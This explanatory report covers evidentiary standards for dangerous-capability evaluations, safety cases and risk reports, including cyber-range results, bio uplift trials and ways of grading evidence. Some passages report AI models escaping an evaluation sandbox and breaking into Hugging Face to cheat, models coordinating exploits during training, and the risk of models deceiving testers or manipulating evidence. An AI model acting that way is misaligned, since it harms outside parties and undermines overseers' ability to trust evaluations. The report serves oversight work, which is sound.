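# Evidentiary standards for dangerous-capability evaluations and safety cases

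## What capability evaluations and safety cases are, and what they use as evidence

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that people can use a system in a particular way without unacceptable risk. Both are used to decide whether a developer should release a powerful model or use it inside the company. Going ahead requires concluding either that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or that there are enough barriers to prevent the harm if it can. Evidentiary standards concern how strong the support for that conclusion must be and how someone who did not produce it can judge whether it is strong enough.

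### One evaluation

A simple example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview worked on this alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt. It took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model.

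Each attempt produces a transcript, a log of one model run that includes the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and their outputs. AISI has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for misbehaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. They contain close to four million messages, or roughly a hundred each.

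AISI concluded from the three successes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The range had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended network.

In biology, what a test measures is further removed from actual harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, compares two studies. In the first, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The second, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage laboratory work. A tester who had run only the first study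 could have misjudged the danger, even though the effect it measured was real.

For this reason it helps to distinguish the test from the judgement that follows it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "evaluation" for the test alone and "assessment" for the whole procedure, including the analysis that links scores to risk. To assess a new model, developers commonly compare it with an older one they already consider safe, test for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, or simulate a long stretch of an attack from end to end, as AISI did.

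### The threshold and the decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

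OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. No single test score can establish whether a model meets either description, because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether a simulated network is hardened enough to stand in for a real one.

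On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it monitored every use of Astra as an agent. On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model does meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had said before the release that the most advanced cyber abilities would go at first to a group of testers.

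### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", preferably as a number. In the paper's illustration, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument is a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims and can include evaluation reports with the test scripts, or reports from outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and through what interface. The illustration also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, after which the developer must write a new case. The system is presumed unsafe until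 the developer has argued otherwise.

A small claim tree for one risk might look like this:

- Offered online to anyone with a free account, the model poses no unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack.
  - To add seriously to that risk, the model would have to be able to take over a defended network without expert help.
  - The model cannot do so.
    - It failed every attempt on a simulated defended network. (This is the evidence.)
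    - The simulated network was no harder than real targets, and the testers gave the model as much help, time and computing as an attacker could.
  - Better tools will not change this during the year that the case covers.

Most of the difficulty in making a safety case lies in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Without that argument, a system's failed attempts in an evaluation show only that it failed those attempts. Developers do sometimes leave the argument out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

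Safety cases come from industries in which failures can kill people. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, date the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following set rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave firms little reason to think through the safety of their own systems. Safety cases spread as the alternative, and later reached defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers adopted the name but left out much of the method. In engineering, a safety case starts with the design and continues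 until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases mostly argue, after the model has been built, that testers did not find any sufficiently serious problems.

### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish system cards and risk reports, but rarely a document titled "safety case". A reviewer should know which kind of document they are reading.

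A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes how the developer tested it and the results. The developer can revise the card after release. OpenAI (2026) amended its card for GPT-6 Astra twice in the last ten days of September. The first amendment added results from updated alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its models, with the reasoning behind that assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, and the company must state in it whether the benefits justify the risks. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's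 *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers three dangers, which the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

A safety case covers one system in one setting, and its author has to connect every piece of evidence to the conclusion. A system card can list all the scores without explaining why the developer thinks they are good enough. Risk reports fall between the two, and some are quite close to safety cases. For example, the chapter on sabotage by AI models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is structured as a series of numbered claims.

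### Who produces the evidence, and who reviews it

Developers test their own models, which they know better than anyone else does. Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test them too. The two worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which concerns a Chinese model. Outside evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, run their own tests and review what developers write.

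At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy also sets conditions for outside reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They also should not be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

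Such rules exist because the developer has a stake in the result. When Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI paused some internal work, added security controls and narrowed the launch; a finding of "below the threshold" would have been less disruptive. The developer also chooses the tests, the number of attempts, the computing budget and when to stop. Even without bad faith, a team under deadline that tries a little less hard to get the best out of its model will tend to get the convenient result, and outsiders can't distinguish that result from a real limit on the model. OpenAI's announcement about Astra ran against its own interest, which is some reason to believe it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from the people who build it.

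Outside reviewers can find fault with a developer's safety argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. After reading the argument and some non-public material, the reviewers wrote in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, since the reviewers were judging only the support for the conclusion.

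### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can take over a certain network. A rule-out claim, that a model lacks a capability or has not reached a threshold, must also hold for all the attempts that nobody made, including those with other prompts, better tools or more computing power. Failures support a rule-out claim only if the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

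In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. AISI warned readers not to infer that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, though this does not prove that the April version could have done it. The same post has a cleaner example, in which only the token budget changed. In one of its test suites, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI lifted the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the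 sixth on every attempt too.

The newest AISI range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure problem cut short the latter's twelfth run. Those 23 successes show that the Astra models can do what the test demanded. Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what Sol cannot do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), citing AISI's technical report, notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve results. Even the Astra results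 are "a floor, not a ceiling", an AISI phrase quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Successes also need checking, because they show an ability only under the conditions of the test. In Zero Energy, a setup error let the Astra models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards and one set of Windows protections, and no human defenders were on duty. Models can also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The cheating made their score on the evaluation worthless, but the break-in was very strong evidence that they could hack.

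### Four kinds of evidence

Safety cases and risk reports include information that people learned in very different ways. Four kinds matter here, and this report gives the rules for telling them apart when it sorts the evidence.

A measurement is verified when someone other than its producer has checked or reproduced its method, raw records and analysis. AISI's result of 12 out of 12 would qualify if an outside team examined the range and the transcripts and reached the same count. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already done part of this work by helping to review the security architecture of the simulated network, but checking the network's design does not verify the runs.

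An unverified log is a record of what a model or system did that nobody has checked for completeness or authenticity. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in connection with three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Without those answers, the number of runs doesn't show that the log is complete, because even a large log can lack the runs that matter.

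A third-party claim is a statement by someone other than the report's author or reviewer, taken on that person's word. The CSIS introduction includes one about the Hugging Face break-in. CSIS attributes to "one timeline" the claim that, weeks before the break-in, OpenAI models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, and that the company patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. The timeline may be accurate, but a reviewer who cites CSIS for it is relying on a secondhand account.

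Speculation is a forecast, analogy or conjecture that no observation yet supports directly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. The people who made the prediction had spent five months building the range, but it was still speculation because no observation directly supported it.

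## Stating the claim and sorting the evidence for it

A reviewer cannot judge a piece of evidence without knowing what claim the developer is using it to support. Almost any test result is compatible with the claim "the model is safe", because it omits the model version, the harm, the users and the period.

### Turning "the model is safe" into something testable

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to an invented model, M, and writes in its draft report that M is safe with respect to cyberattacks. A reviewer could send the sentence back and ask for something like this:

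> Version 2.1 of M takes over a defended network like the one in our test range in fewer than 5% of attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. This applies when M works through our public interface with web access and a place to run code, but with no human expert steering it. The claim holds for six months after release, or until we change the model or its tools. It supports selling access to M on our own servers, but not publishing M's weights.

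The last sentence matters because anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The new claim is better because it could be shown to be false. The developer can also use it to work out how much testing to do. If the attempts are independent and M succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.95 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 straight failures would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten failures would not be enough, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. Even 59 failures would be evidence only about this one network, so the developer needs a separate argument that real networks are at least as hard.

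Specifying the version has mattered in practice. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial of how much each model helps novices plan a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledges in the models' system card that the Sonnet 4 trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. For one long virology task, the company tested variants with their refusals removed, which should reveal a model's full ability, but the final versions scored higher even with their refusals intact.

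Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognise that a risk assessment should cover, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

A claim about added risk also needs a baseline. Anthropic measured help with weapons against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. A model might add a lot to those tools but almost nothing to what rival models already offer, so "this model adds little risk" can be false on the first baseline and true on the second. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a claim relative to existing systems a marginal claim, as opposed to an absolute one. They reviewed 112 studies and found that marginal claims often rest on a comparison with an existing system without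 establishing how safe that system is. Showing that a model is no worse than the last version gives little assurance if nobody assessed the last version properly.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk that other developers already create. If the argument that a model adds little to existing risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

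### How much proof, and from whom

How much proof a claim needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. A civil court usually decides for the side whose account is more probable, while a criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, because jailing an innocent person is a worse mistake than misjudging a debt. For a developer, putting heavy safeguards on a harmless model is a mistake that costs money and annoys customers until the safeguards are removed, but releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is a mistake it may be unable to undo.

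A claim used to justify fewer safeguards needs more proof than a claim used to justify extra ones. The proof needed also depends on how far the model is from the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a comparison with an older, accepted model is usually enough for models well behind the frontier. If the comparison is inconclusive, developers turn to slower methods such as trials with human participants. Similarly, the EU Code will often require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

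Anthropic's policy requires stronger evidence as models become more capable. When sabotage is merely plausible, the argument that a model will not sabotage its developer may be simple and may rely on the model's limited capabilities. Once AI systems can automate research, they might do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. At that point, Anthropic calls for very high evidentiary standards, including careful examination of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

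The policy does not include a measure of "high". It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. The lack of measurable standards is common among developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the evidence is sufficient.

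Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from how much evidence is required. The party that bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a safety case that party is the developer, because the case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a company applying this rule to itself.

### "We ruled it out" and "we could not rule it out"

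In May 2025 Anthropic's safeguards came in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added filters that watch a model's inputs and outputs for help with such weapons, and better protection against theft of the weights. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, ASL-3 also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, so an inconclusive result counted against releasing the model under ASL-2.

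Anthropic uses two kinds of test. If a model fails a rule-out test, the company concludes that the model is below the capability threshold. If the model passes a rule-in test, which is harder and often involves human participants, the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. Many models meet neither condition.

In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

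A ratio of 2.53 is a pass if the threshold is applied mechanically, but Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. The arithmetic supports that judgment. The groups were tiny, and the company reported each average with a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86.

The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic had set a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, where the threshold was 27, and it never designed DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Every participant in the trial with novices also made critical errors.

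Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, that testing was continuing, and that the company might return to ASL-2.

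So "could not rule it out" described the evidence, but readers easily take it as a finding about the model. The subtitle of Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this mistake when it described Opus 4 as a model the company had classified as risky, although the article itself reported that Anthropic had not reached a definite view. It is just as wrong to conclude that a model is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous. Opus 4 had been through about a dozen tests, with results near the threshold, but a developer that had run no tests could truthfully use the same phrase. A reviewer should ask which of these situations applies.

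The "ruled out" claims in the same system card drew less attention but mattered more, because no further safeguard would make up for an error. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, although the model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Both scores were above the rule-out line, in the zone where Anthropic's own rules called for additional evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line, which is true, but a rule-out claim requires scores below the rule-out line. Anthropic also had other evidence. Sonnet 4's ratio in the trial with novices was only 1.70, and Deloitte's experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. The conclusion may well have been right, but it rested on an overall judgement rather than on the model failing every test meant to rule the danger out.

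Tests can also stop being useful for ruling out a capability. Anthropic had treated a success rate below 20% on one programming exercise as ruling out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or about 33%, and the company declared the exercise no longer valid for ruling anything out. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research had also become increasingly difficult, and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a sabotage risk report to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

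Placing the burden of proof on a developer means less if the developer also decides whether it has met that burden. Obsolete made this criticism, and pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. The policy in force in May 2025 set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise covered. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it has a defined process for changes, which requires board approval. A reviewer should therefore judge the evidence against the standard in force when the developer ran the tests, and check whether that standard has changed since.

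Anthropic still used cautious wording in July 2026, when it wrote that it treats a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons. Treating the model as having this ability is a decision about safeguards, and a reviewer should not cite it as a measurement.

### What the law requires of the evidence

Lawmakers have built on company policies like Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that do so.

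The EU has the most detailed rules about method. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the EU's Code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and according to the same overview, the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model.

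Under that chapter, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Quick automated tests along the way don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations, but the full assessment does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, summarises one of these standards. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, must be at least state-of-the-art. It must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers and match what a would-be attacker could manage. A test in which the model failed because of a carelessly written prompt would not meet this standard.

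The developer then decides whether to go ahead based on whether the risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The developer writes the acceptance criteria itself, but it must justify them and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains them. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Developers also need to start keeping records before anything goes wrong because, according to the European Commission's text, information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices.

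California relies more on disclosure. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Stelling and colleagues note that developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A vague commitment, such as a promise to act "as appropriate", is hard for a regulator to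 enforce.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. That comes close to requiring evidence that someone else can verify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect at the start of 2027. A reviewer should check the amended statute, not the June 2025 version, before telling a developer that New York requires replicable records.

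### Sorting each item by where it came from

With the claim fixed, the reviewer goes through the evidence and sorts it by provenance: who produced it, how, when, and through whose hands it passed. The thing to sort is a single statement of fact, usually a sentence or part of one. Whole documents do not sort well, because a carefully checked result and a guess can share a paragraph. Three questions place most items:

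1. Has anyone observed this? If not, it is speculation.
2. Is there a record of the observation, or only someone's word? If a third party's word is all there is, it is a third-party claim.
3. Has someone other than the producer checked the method, the raw records and the analysis? If so, it is a verified measurement. If not, it is an unverified log.

The third question applies to the most common item in system cards, a score that the developer obtained on its own test. Such a score summarises the developer's own records, so however precise it looks, it belongs with the unverified logs until an outsider has checked those records. A partial check is not enough. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's trial with novices, which makes the grades more believable but does not show whether the two groups were comparable or whether Anthropic analysed the grades correctly.

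On its own, a verified measurement can support only statements about what a model did under the tested conditions, including how often. It is already in the highest category of evidence, but a second team can extend what it supports by repeating the test with different tools or more computing power.

A reviewer given an unverified log wants to know who exported it, whether anyone could have edited it, and whether any runs are missing. If the log looks genuine, it can support a claim that something happened at least once and help reviewers decide what to test next. It cannot support a rate, still less a claim that something never happened, because both depend on the runs that might be missing. To move the log into a stronger class of evidence, an outsider could check the number of runs against a separate record, such as the computing bill, then reread the raw records and redo the analysis.

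Anyone assessing a third-party claim should find out whether the speaker saw the event or heard about it, and whether they gain from being believed. The speaker may be entirely trustworthy. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests the models and shares only high-level results because the details are secret. Anthropic has little choice but to take the agency's word. A claim like this can justify a test or a precaution. It should not be the only support for a rule-out claim unless secrecy leaves no alternative, in which case the developer should say so openly. Obtaining the underlying records turns the claim into an unverified log, and checking them can turn it into a verified measurement.

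Speculation is also useful. Under the EU Code, developers can draw on forecasts of general trends when they analyse a risk, and forecasts help them choose what to test and how large a safety margin to leave. But a forecast cannot show that a model lacks an ability today. It remains speculation however many experts agree with it, and an observation that supports it counts as a separate piece of evidence. A reviewer should also ask what would prove the forecast wrong, and by when.

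Sorting the evidence does not settle how much each item counts, because that also depends on whether the item suggests danger or safety. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, one reason it gave in its report was that some outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. As published, this is a third-party claim without numbers, but it was still a good reason to add safeguards. If the same testers had reported that the model seemed harmless, their impression would not have been enough to remove any safeguards. Whether to exclude a badly supported item or only discount it is a separate decision, made after the sorting.

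### One paragraph, sentence by sentence

Here is an invented paragraph of the sort that a risk report might contain:

> Model M failed all 60 attempts on our defended range, and a government institute re-ran the test and confirmed the result. In 40,000 internal runs, M never tried to leave its test environment. A security firm that used M for a month told us it was no more useful to attackers than last year's model. Attackers are unlikely to close the gap before our next report. We therefore conclude that M poses no serious cyber risk.

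It reads as one smooth argument. Split up, it looks like this:

| Statement | Kind | What the reviewer does next |
|---|---|---|
| M failed 60 of 60 attempts, and an institute confirmed it | Verified measurement, if the institute agrees | Get the institute's own account, and see whether it checked the records and analysis or only repeated the runs |
| M never tried to leave its environment in 40,000 runs | Unverified log | Ask how the developer searched the runs, and whether 40,000 is all of them |
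| A security firm found M no more useful than last year's model | Third-party claim | Ask for the firm's test records, and who paid for the work |
| Attackers are unlikely to close the gap in time | Speculation | Ask what the forecast rests on, and what would show that it was wrong |
| M poses no serious cyber risk | None: this is the conclusion | Ask which of the items above it needs in order to be true |

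In the first row, the developer reports that the institute confirmed the result, so the confirmation is only the developer's word until the reviewer has seen the institute's account. The conclusion in the last row covers all serious cyber risk, but the one well-supported item concerns a single simulated network. The second sentence, about leaving the test environment, is relevant to whether M misbehaves but does little to show that M can't help an attacker. Without the forecast and the security firm's opinion, the remaining evidence supports a much narrower claim, close to the one about version 2.1 that the reviewer asked for at the start.

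### Other schemes for grading evidence

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven types by the method that produced it and suggest what to check in each.

| Type | Examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, attempts to provoke misbehaviour, user studies | Representative data, repeatable procedure, coverage of real uses |
| Comparative | Benchmarks against people or older systems | Fair comparison, same scope, statistical significance |
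| Model-based | Simulations and probability models of harm | Open assumptions, fit with real data, sensitivity to changed inputs |
| Expert-derived | Structured expert judgement, scenario exercises, forecasts | Range of expertise, visible reasoning, stated uncertainty |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proofs that a property holds | Sound proof, and a match between the proved model and the real system |
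| Operational | Logs and monitoring from real use, audit trails | Recency, authenticity, link to the right version |
| Mechanistic | Studies of a model's internal workings | Whether the explanation accounts for the behaviour |

The wording of the last check is this section's interpretation of their aim for such evidence, which is to link a model's internal mechanisms to the behaviour testers observe.

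This scheme sorts evidence by method rather than provenance, and a reviewer can use both. An empirical test might be a verified measurement or an unverified log, depending on whether an outsider has checked it. The expert-derived type groups a specialist's review of actual test results with a forecast, which a sort by provenance would separate. In the studies they reviewed, Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases used plenty of testing and audit material without stating how independent, recent or reproducible it was, so a reader who knew the method still could not tell how far to trust the result.

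Intelligence agencies have worked on that problem for much longer. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the Second World War and NATO countries still use, gives each report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that nobody can judge. Analysts assign the two grades separately because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. A respected laboratory's surprising result that nobody has repeated might get A3, while an anonymous leak that two independent records confirm would get F1.

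Two features carry over well to AI. The grades F and 6 separate "we cannot tell" from "probably false", a distinction that readers of the Opus 4 decision tended to miss. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from other sources, so a developer's blog post, system card and press interview about the same test do not confirm one another. The letter grade carries over less well, because a developer might be very reliable about scores but less so about whether its own product has crossed a costly threshold. A single grade for the company would hide that difference.

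Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence community's standard for analysis, is mainly about how analysts write. They must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. In the invented paragraph, the "therefore" in the last sentence properly marks a judgement, but the sentence before it breaks the directive's rule by stating a forecast as flatly as the test results. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Safety cases could do the same, but they would need a different scale, because the directive's lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%, whereas the illustration by Buhl and colleagues called for a yearly probability of mass death below one in ten million.

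It is unconfirmed whether any AI developer, testing institute or regulator has formally adopted a scale of this kind. Anthropic's version 3.4 rules for the contents of risk reports do not include one. Under these rules, a report should include evaluations, their results and other evidence the company considered, and outside reviewers should judge whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning strong. The rules do not require anyone to label each item by its source, so reviewers must sort the evidence themselves.

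## Producing a measurement that a reviewer can rely on

A developer's own score is unverified until an outsider has checked it. Whether an outsider can do so depends on what the developer did before and during the test, including whether it set a pass mark before seeing the results and kept the transcripts.

The table lists what a reviewer needs, roughly in the order the developer has to provide it, and how a report tends to look when an item is missing.

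| What the measurement needs | How a report looks without it |
|---|---|
| A pass mark set before the test | It gives a score and a verdict, but no score that would have changed the verdict |
| Tasks that measure the ability in question (construct validity) | The test is named after a danger, but there is no sample question and no argument linking the two |
| Adequate elicitation | It omits the tools, the budget, the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards |
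| A human or earlier-model baseline | A percentage stands alone |
| Enough independent trials | It says "0%" without a count, or adds up repeated runs of a few tasks |
| Checked grading | An AI model graded the answers, and no person graded a sample |
| Stated uncertainty | Scores have a decimal place but no margin of error |
| Raw records that the developer has kept | It has only averages, and doesn't account for runs that crashed or that the testers threw out |
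| A rerun by someone else | Every figure comes from the developer |

### STREAM, a standard for reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information must be in the report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper earns no points. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

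STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks as long as a reader could find the flaws. The checklist also doesn't cover whether the developer kept its raw records or whether anyone else reran the test, so a reviewer has to ask about the last two rows of the table separately.

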